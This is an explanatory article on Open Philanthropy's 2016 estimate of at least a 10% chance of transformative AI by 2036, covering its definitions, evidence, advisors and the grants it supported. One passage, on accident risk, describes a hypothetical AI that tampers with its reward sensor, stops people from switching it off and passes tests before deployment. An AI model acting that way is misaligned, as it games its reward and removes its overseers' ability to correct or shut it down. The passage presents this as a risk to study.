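# Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years

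## What Open Philanthropy predicted in May 2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the leader of Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Open Philanthropy is a San Francisco organisation that researches causes and advises very wealthy donors on grants. "Transformative AI" is its own term for AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky published the forecast in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as background to a decision to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year.

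Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends evidence-backed charities to donors of all sizes. In 2011 it opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving (Karnofsky 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). GiveWell Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, was still part of GiveWell when the forecast appeared, and became a separate company in June 2017. Its staff chose causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a similar fund paid, so the money was mostly Tuna's and Moskovitz's. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped the two donors give away more than $4 billion,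 according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Karnofsky left in 2024 and now works for the AI company Anthropic, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Karnofsky was sceptical at first. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, he wrote that in 2007 he first encountered the worry that advanced AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. Almost nobody with relevant expertise seemed to share it, so he inferred that the experts had good counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, lists what changed his mind: conversations with machine learning researchers after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, the favourable reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded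 that no field had real expertise on the question, so the experts' silence meant little. His views on timing changed separately, during 2015, and were still quite recent when he published the forecast.

### The two definitions

Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything in a given cause could compare with them. He suggested the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought that most causes offered nothing comparable. New technologies and ideas, produced by human intelligence, had largely driven both revolutions, and he saw a serious possibility that progress in AI could set off another change of that size. His short definition of transformative AI was therefore AI that would precipitate "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

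Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves much to the reader's judgement, so he added a detailed definition that is met if any one of three conditions holds.

- The science condition: AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people eventually come to regard that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
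- The jobs condition: AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's total wages.
- The AI-centred technology condition: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that itself consists mainly of AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The science condition is about what AI could do alone, though Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working with such systems and make faster progress that way. He stressed unaided research to distinguish these systems clearly from the AI of 2016. The jobs condition covers only the tasks of 2016 jobs, so new occupations do not change it. An AI could also meet one half of the jobs condition without the other. Pay differs enormously between countries and occupations, so an AI that handled well-paid desk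 work could in principle do the work that earns over half of world wages while most of the world's workers still did things it could not.

Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than the ones already in use. Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All three terms require a broad range of abilities, and a system with that range would almost certainly satisfy the jobs condition too. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky allowed one exception, a system that cost more than the workers it could replace, but he thought this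 minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

Transformative AI would not have to be an AGI. Karnofsky imagined AI that could analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up technological progress about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could be transformative even if it were useless at most other work and therefore not an AGI.

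He included cases like this for two reasons. First, their benefits and dangers might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, transformative AI is more likely if it can come about in many ways than if it must come about in one particular way, which directly affects the forecast. Leaving aside the exception about cost, anyone who gives high-level machine intelligence some probability by a certain date should give transformative AI at least the same probability by then.

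### Two floors and no best guess

The exact claim was a probability of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Both numbers are lower bounds, and Karnofsky did not state his best guess in the post beyond writing that it was 10% or higher. A private estimate of either 12% or 40% would fit the claim. Saying that Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI a 10% chance therefore treats a lower bound as a point estimate.

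A probability expresses how likely an event is, given what the forecaster knows. Its robustness is how little that number would change if someone studied the question much more. A person might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to one candidate winning a two-way election in a country they know nothing about. The coin estimate is more robust, because no amount of study would change it, while an afternoon's reading could change the election estimate a lot.

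Karnofsky made this concrete by imagining a "maximally thorough investigation" of when transformative AI would arrive. He was fairly confident, though not highly so, that the investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. He thought his own best guess was very unlikely to fall below 10% without a great deal of further work or new information, which he expected to take at least six to twelve months.

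This forecast is hard to score by waiting for the deadline, because anyone with a 10% estimate would still have thought it 90% likely that 2036 would pass without transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives by then, a forecaster who said 10% will have given that outcome ten times the probability of one who said 1%, which counts heavily in the first forecaster's favour. If it does not arrive, the two will have given that outcome probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, a ratio of 1.1, which hardly separates them. The claim about robustness is easier to test early, since later and more careful investigations can come out above or below 10% long before 2036.

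### What would count as arrival

Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI is less precise than the 10% and 20-year figures attached to it. The jobs condition is about ability, so it could be checked by measuring what AI systems can do and what they cost, even if no employer had yet replaced anyone. The condition about AI-centred technology is about historical effect. The science condition involves both, because the AI must be able to do the research alone and the resulting technology must later turn out to have driven a transition.

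Partly for this reason, AI can meet either the short or the detailed definition without meeting the other, as Karnofsky noted. If AI could do most jobs at human cost but governments forbade employers to use it, it would meet the detailed definition and might never bring about a transition. If AI systems and human researchers together repeatedly doubled the pace of technology, and neither could have done so alone, AI would have helped to precipitate the transition without any system doing the whole of a scientist's job unaided. Karnofsky's own example of a system that reads papers and designs experiments is close to this second case, since somebody still has to run the experiments. He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one as well. Because he used the detailed definition for his predictions wherever the extra detail helped, the 10% is best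 read as applying to that definition's three conditions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is unclear what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of. They proposed three levels of change. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, and only this level corresponds to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI.

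They also pointed out that scholars do not agree that any single technology, including the steam engine, brought about the industrial revolution by itself. This makes the two conditions that require a main driver hard to apply. If historians still disagree about the causes of a transition two centuries old, they are unlikely to have agreed by 2036 on what is causing a new one.

Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who read the short definition misjudged the scale of change it described, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On his chart, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black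 Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also larger than the changes around the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, AI could become as important as electricity without being transformative.

In a footnote, though, Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less "lock in" an impact of this size within the next few decades, but did not necessarily expect people to feel it by then. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been all but guaranteed, although most of it still lay ahead. The 2016 forecast therefore requires the AI to be developed by 2036, but its consequences may come later.

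James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but an observer in 1810 would have found almost no effect from steam in Britain's growth figures. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that stationary steam engines contributed very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Steam did not supply as much power to the economy as water did until that year, and even then the engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Steam's largest contribution to productivity growth came in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts put the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity in the United States.

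On Muehlhauser's reading, an ordinary-looking economy in 2036 would not by itself refute the forecast. But an observer in 1810 could not have confirmed that a transition was inevitable, either. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure steam engines early in the century, but Crafts notes that these made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and nobody in 1810 could have been sure that it would be. Historians can judge only afterwards, if at all, whether a transition was already inevitable at a given date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible only once it has happened, which avoids this problem but doesn't help with a deadline that may fall before the effects do. Muehlhauser's reading therefore makes the forecast easier to fulfil but harder to check. It leaves the jobs condition as the only one of the three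 that could be settled in 2036 without knowing what happened later.

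## How Karnofsky arrived at 10%

Karnofsky drew on surveys of AI researchers, extrapolations of computing power, and long private discussions with a few researchers about what AI still could not do. He presented the surveys and extrapolations first because he expected readers to look for them, but he gave the discussions much more weight. He thought that anyone could check the surveys and extrapolations, but that they would not have justified his estimate on their own.

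### Expert surveys

Some prominent researchers had implied in public that advanced AI was very far off. Andrew Ng, for example, compared working on the danger of evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky acknowledged that Ng might be right about some kinds of AI, but he could not find a systematic argument for such long timelines, and he preferred surveys to brief public remarks.

The survey Karnofsky found most useful came from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Karnofsky used the answers of only one group, the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. He followed Muehlhauser's (2016) review of AI timelines. Muehlhauser thought the other available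 surveys had mostly polled people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level machines, or people chosen by no objective standard.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences the same question in early 2017. The last column shows their answers.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Müller and Bostrom: most-cited scientists, median | Müller and Bostrom: most-cited scientists, mean | Walsh: AI experts, median |
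|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 2061 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 2109 |

The means are later than the medians because a few people named very distant years, but the most-cited scientists' 10% date falls before 2036 by both measures. A straight line between their 10% and 50% dates gives a chance by 2036 of about 28% using the medians and about 12% using the means. Transformative AI is easier to achieve, so its probability should be at least as high. Walsh's experts were more cautious, but their 10% date still falls just within Karnofsky's 20 years.

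Only 29 of the 100 scientists replied. Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics might have been less likely to respond, so they sent personal emails urging 17 of the others to take part. Two did, and both expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the group's average. This is mildly reassuring, but two replies are far too few to settle the matter. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom they had invited as part of another group, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Walsh complained that most of the survey's 170 respondents were not leading experts, and that the largest group had come from a conference on artificial general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the survey's overall figures, which Karnofsky did not use.

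Karnofsky still distrusted every survey on the subject, mainly because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, supports his doubts. Respondents gave a 10% chance within 9 years, and a 50% chance within 45, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about the full automation of labour instead, the figures were 20 and 122 years. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, yet the 50% date was 77 years later for the second question.

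Karnofsky thought surveys could be wrong in either direction. People who agree to answer them may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, and so expect it too soon. But respondents who extrapolated from past progress might overlook how fast the field was growing. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion to it. Averaging the answers could also hide important estimates. If a few researchers were working on an approach general enough to produce transformative AI, the average would give their estimates the same weight as everyone else's.

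Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when high-level machine intelligence will arrive pick a date between ten and fifty years away, because ten may feel like the earliest reasonable answer and anything beyond fifty may feel overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of published forecasts, he thought the typical predicted date had been receding by about one year per year. His own 70% interval for its arrival was 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. If he split the remaining 30% evenly between earlier and later dates, he was giving it about a 15% chance within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with his confident prediction, in the same review, that it would not arrive in that time.

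### Computing power and the brain

Another way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when that much computing power will be affordable. The estimates in Muehlhauser's review varied widely. By one method, computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour. By another, an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055, depending on the assumptions.

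Muehlhauser gave this approach very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. For example, computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could survive on its own outdoors and build a home with others of its kind.

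The extrapolations agreed fairly well with the surveys, but Karnofsky doubted that the two were independent. Futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had published well-known hardware forecasts, and many of the experts may have had these in mind when they answered. He concluded only that computers might already have the brain's processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of reaching it within 20 years.

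### Many specialised insights or a few general ones

Karnofsky's main argument was about how many separate discoveries AI still needed. He distinguished the things people do with their minds, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that make them possible. If each ability needs its own algorithm, a machine scientist would need separate methods for reading papers, spotting important questions, designing experiments and handling equipment, and progress would be piecemeal. But if the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, with small changes, for nearly everything it does, a few discoveries might bring rapid progress across a huge range of work.

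Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both pictures. Much past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but he saw deep learning as evidence that this might be changing. Deep learning is a general way of fitting very complex models, usually neural networks with many layers, to data. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, compiled a list of recent results that Karnofsky's advisors thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers.

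- In the ImageNet image recognition contest, a program counts as wrong if the correct label is not among its top five guesses. The best team's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning produced a drop of 9.4 percentage points in 2012 alone, when about 3 points a year was typical.
- On Switchboard, a standard speech recognition test, the older method had an error rate of about 24% in 2011. Deep networks cut that to about 16% the same year and about 8% by 2015. Late in 2015 a system called Deep Speech 2 beat trained people on three of four transcription tasks.
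- In 2015 a deep learning system reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games, and its designers did not have to tune it for each game.
- AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won eight of ten games against a professional in October 2015. In March 2016 an improved version won four of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players.

The post and its footnotes contain several qualifications. The image classifiers did badly on pictures very unlike those in ImageNet. AlphaGo had so much money and hardware behind it that its wins were perhaps not a great surprise. When researchers applied deep learning to describing images, translating phrases or answering questions, the results often fell well short of human performance. The Atari researchers trained a separate copy of their system for each game, and Open Philanthropy noted that a single system able to play them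 all would have been far more impressive. The Atari result was still relevant to Karnofsky's argument, which depended on general methods, because the same method had learned many games.

Karnofsky concluded that there was a "live possibility" of reaching transformative AI through further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope and generality. The results in vision, speech and games showed that one method could be useful in very different fields, but not how many more such methods AI needed or how long researchers would take to find them. To get from a possibility to an estimate of 10%, he needed some idea of what was missing.

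### The core open problems

Karnofsky relied on three technical advisors. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. The three had spent several months writing a document on the "core open problems" of AI, important kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. They also discussed research that might lead to solutions. Open Philanthropy invited them to meet at its offices with three other early-career researchers, and all six then worked on the document together.

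Karnofsky came away thinking the number of core problems was not clearly large, although the group might have missed many. Some might share a solution, and many might yield to continued improvements in deep learning. None clearly required a long series of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain. He contrasted this with the life sciences, where slow experiments and regulation often make delays easy to foresee. The only problem he named was unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data. He wrote that it might prove very hard and slow the whole field, but he saw no reason to expect this with confidence.

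Taken together, the participants' views pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This is the closest the post comes to a direct source for the figure. Karnofsky did not report individual estimates or explain how he combined them.

Karnofsky hoped that the six would publish the document, but left the decision to them. No public version has come to light, and his review of the year's AI work in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* does not mention it. In June 2016, the three advisors and three other co-authors did publish a list of open problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It sets out five research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects. It does not list abilities that AI lacked, and it cannot be used to check the 10% estimate.

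### Objections and replies

Karnofsky had sometimes heard the argument that AI researchers' current forecasts deserve little trust because the field had raised false alarms before. In a separate review of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found one period that fit this description, from 1956 to 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But opinion was divided, and in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near the field, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. The boom of the early 1980s, which people often count as another false alarm, was mainly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial tasks.

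Karnofsky concluded from this history that there had been at least one false alarm and that researchers had been fairly careful since the 1970s. He would discount their enthusiasm somewhat but saw little reason in the record to discount it further. He also admitted there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts.

Muehlhauser considered what he would have concluded about AI himself at the time. He thought he might well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Minsky and Herbert Simon if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to them. More than 40 hours of study would probably have brought him closer to sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He might also have found Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique of AI he judged largely correct. Karnofsky had spent about a year on the question, so he was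 not a hurried newcomer. But he too relied heavily on a few people working at the forefront of the field, and he had not found a critic like Dreyfus whose views he could weigh against theirs.

Another objection was that such an extreme claim needs exceptionally strong evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed, but replied that two comparable transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years average out to a 0.4% chance per 20 years, and one in 300 years to about 7%. Karnofsky had a reason to prefer the higher rate, since each revolution sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely. But even 7% is below his 10% minimum, and it covers transitions of every kind, not only those that AI might cause. History can make the forecast less outlandish, but the rest of the support has to come from evidence about AI.

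He also pointed out that the surveys implied at least a 90% chance well within 200 years. But Müller and Bostrom left anyone who answered "never" out of their averages. Across their four groups, 16.5% of respondents said the chance would never reach 90%, so experts agreed less than the averages suggest.

Karnofsky had used the last objection himself. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that handing over your wallet seems justified even if he is almost certainly lying. In 2012 Karnofsky criticised supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for reasoning this way. They had told him that MIRI's goal was important enough to make it the best charity even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. In Open Philanthropy's longer account of how his views had changed, he acknowledged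 that MIRI itself opposed such arguments.

In 2016 Karnofsky still believed that being unable to show that a probability is very low is no reason to call it fairly high. He thought his estimate avoided this mistake because it followed a serious investigation that could have led to a different conclusion. The estimate was also large enough for him to distinguish from other probabilities, and he gave two other ambitious technologies a chance of 5% or less over the same period.

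A 10% chance is not tiny, so the objection about multiplying a vast benefit by a tiny chance does not apply. But Karnofsky also defended the figure by saying that he could find no solid justification for going below 10%. A few lines earlier, he had written that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood at all, which counts against 10% as much as against 5%. The figure needed positive support, most of which came from the advisors.

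Karnofsky wrote that he could have given a much lower figure if the core open problems had looked more numerous and diverse, or if the advisors had given lower probabilities. Surveys that put the 10% date much later, or a clear sign that brain-level computing power was still several decades away, would have lowered it less. The two findings that mattered most both came from the group that wrote the document. If its members had overlooked a major obstacle, their list of problems would have been too short and their probabilities too high, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

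### How far to trust the advisors

Karnofsky openly acknowledged this weakness. The three advisors were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They were junior, did not represent AI researchers as a whole, and had been talking with him about AI risk for some time. In 2013, Amodei and Steinhardt had joined him at a meeting with MIRI about its strategy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

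He justified relying on them by saying that they had discussed the question in far more detail than survey respondents were likely to have done, and that he had no access to anyone else who was doing so. Ideally, he would have gathered leading researchers from many fields and perhaps used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing one another's. He thought this might take years, and that the researchers might not agree to it.

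These are good reasons to listen to the advisors, but they do not remove the bias that Karnofsky had suspected in the surveys. The bias may even have been worse among the advisors, because he needed people who would spend months on speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers, and a researcher who thought transformative AI was a century away had little reason to volunteer. He also discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers, in confidential and often short conversations, and saw few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable, but the same might have been true of an estimate of 3%.

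Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to come to share his view of the core open problems unless they became experts or developed similar trust in experts of their own. A sceptical reader in 2016 could therefore accept that transformative AI by 2036 was a real possibility, and that the surveys loosely supported the 10% figure, but could not confirm that it was moderately robust.

Amodei and Olah were among the seven founders of Anthropic in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki. Karnofsky now works there on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The company did not exist in 2016, so a stake in it cannot have influenced the estimate. Amodei's and Olah's later careers fit Karnofsky's view that they were at the cutting edge of AI research and understood where it might lead. Those careers are much weaker evidence that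 the two could reliably estimate the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, since Minsky and Simon were also at the cutting edge when they made AI forecasts that proved wrong.

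## How the estimate supported grants on AI risk

In a companion post on the Open Philanthropy blog, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky argued for acting on the forecast. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much a funder can achieve). Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He planned a bigger bet on it in 2016 than on Open Philanthropy's other focus areas, mostly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He did not claim to know how things would turn out. The bet was an example of hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's term for backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the rest.

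### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky expected progress in AI to do more good than harm, but he saw two main ways transformative AI could lead to a global catastrophe. Misuse risk is the danger that authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power use the technology for their own ends. Accident risk is the danger that AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. His example was a system that learns to maximise a reward signal, as DeepMind's Atari player learned to maximise its score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It could pass every test beforehand, because it might find this strategy only once it was very sophisticated and had a lot of real-world data.

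His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he noted that people he had spoken to disagreed enormously about this. He gave less weight to the unemployment and inequality that automation might bring, which would probably build up slowly enough for governments to respond.

AI research was a large and growing field, but only a few organisations focused on its risks. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had paid for most of a grant programme on AI safety but was now focusing on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit lab. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He conceded that well-funded labs might do all the useful safety work themselves.

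Tractability had long been Holden Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He worried that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that work on a technology so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile. But he argued that philanthropy is well suited to supporting young fields patiently, and that even if the first projects proved useless, they could increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks.

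### What the argument needed from the forecast

Karnofsky compared causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. He thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much higher than those of any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored that they were still higher after being multiplied by 10%.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the size of the discount. Suppose a policy reform is certain to produce 100 units of benefit, while the same money spent on AI risk produces a benefit only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years.

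| Benefit of the AI work if transformative AI arrives | Expected benefit at a 10% chance | Expected benefit at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

At a 10% probability, the AI work is the better choice if its benefit is more than ten times that of the reform, and at 1%, the benefit must be more than a hundred times as large. A donor who accepts the middle row therefore needs the probability to be at least 10%, a claim Karnofsky held with only moderate robustness, while a donor who accepts the bottom row needs it to be only at least 1%, of which he was highly confident. Karnofsky claimed only that the stakes were high enough to justify the work at 10%. He did not say whether they would be at 1%, though he did call the potential damage from misuse nearly limitless.

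The left-hand column also depends on two unstated probabilities: that transformative AI would otherwise go badly, and that a grant would prevent this. If a disaster were 10% likely and a grant removed a thousandth of that risk, the expected benefit would be only one ten-thousandth of the value of avoiding the disaster. Karnofsky put no number on either probability, so a reader who accepted his forecast could still reject the conclusion.

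The forecast also made the cause urgent. Karnofsky thought a philanthropist should treat twenty years as a short time, because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it worked by helping organisations and research fields grow. A funder who waited until transformative AI was clearly close might have no time left to build a field.

Finally, the forecast weakened an objection that Karnofsky had once taken seriously, that transformative AI would work so differently from the AI of 2016 that safety research done then would be irrelevant. He thought this much less persuasive if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, because researchers would have less time to replace their methods, and weaker still if deep learning and a few more breakthroughs were enough to produce it. After more conversations about the open technical problems, he had also come to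 believe that plenty of research was worth doing no matter when transformative AI arrived.

Karnofsky said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would have given it a lower priority in 2016.

### Reservations and a check on them

Karnofsky listed many reservations in the Open Philanthropy post. He worried that he was in an echo chamber, with his closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. He also worried about doing harm, because talk of AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, since it could slow beneficial systems or drive research underground or abroad. Researchers who feared such rules might become hostile to any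 discussion of risk. Catastrophic accidents might also turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make the early work look like a waste.

To test its thinking, Open Philanthropy approached AI researchers whom its staff did not know well, and tried especially hard to find sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most researchers seemed broadly supportive. Open Philanthropy became slightly more optimistic about the cause.

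This was a reasonable but weak check. A few prominent researchers who Open Philanthropy suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 conversations probably overstated support. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI. One of Karnofsky's worries was that grants in the area would provoke a backlash among researchers, but the goodwill in these conversations suggested that they would not.

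### The OpenAI grant

In 2015, Open Philanthropy helped fund a request for research proposals issued by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its later grantees included MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended a far larger grant to OpenAI, of $30 million over three years at $10 million a year. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for safety research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader partnership in reply.

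Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, though it thought general support for OpenAI would probably also be useful. It wanted to be close to one of the few labs working explicitly towards transformative AI, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. The 20-year scenario helped justify the size of the grant. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, AI risk would matter more than most causes, and a leading lab would probably have far more influence over events than a group working only on safety. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would prepare it for many situations.

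The same page disclosed unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising labs largely on the basis of its technical advisors' views. Amodei contributed to the forecast, advised the funder and worked for the lab that received the money. Disclosing these ties let readers take them into account but did not make the advice independent.

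Critics later argued that the grant had given OpenAI a reputation for safety, encouraged people to work there and helped pay to develop the technology that Open Philanthropy feared. They also thought it had given Open Philanthropy little influence. Karnofsky gave up his board seat after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Defenders replied that the grant's purpose had been to influence OpenAI's governance, and that Altman's return had not been inevitable even after his dismissal, let alone in 2017.

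Whether the grant sped OpenAI up is less clear. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its other backers would have given more.

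Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a winner, a model impressive enough to attract serious investment. On those figures, $30 million gives a lab with no other money about a 26% chance of at least one winner. The same amount would raise the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that could already afford 100 draws, and would make almost no difference to a lab with $1 billion. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect on OpenAI's progress depends largely on how much of that money the lab could have counted on.

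### The dispute of December 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a broader criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI too late, underestimated the chance that AI would destroy humanity, and based its funding decisions on both mistakes. His main example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner and feared it more had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

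Yudkowsky did not accept the 10% estimate as a defence. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week. On this view, a respectable organisation that publishes a modest probability can reduce people's alarm.

Several people who replied questioned whether the timelines had been as long as Yudkowsky thought. Toby Ord, an Oxford effective altruist whom Yudkowsky had criticized, had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 when they expected AGI. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy had generally expected advanced AI sooner than the dates in Cotra's report. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had set a very high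 bar, AI that could raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, and he thought a median of about 2050 for that was still reasonable.

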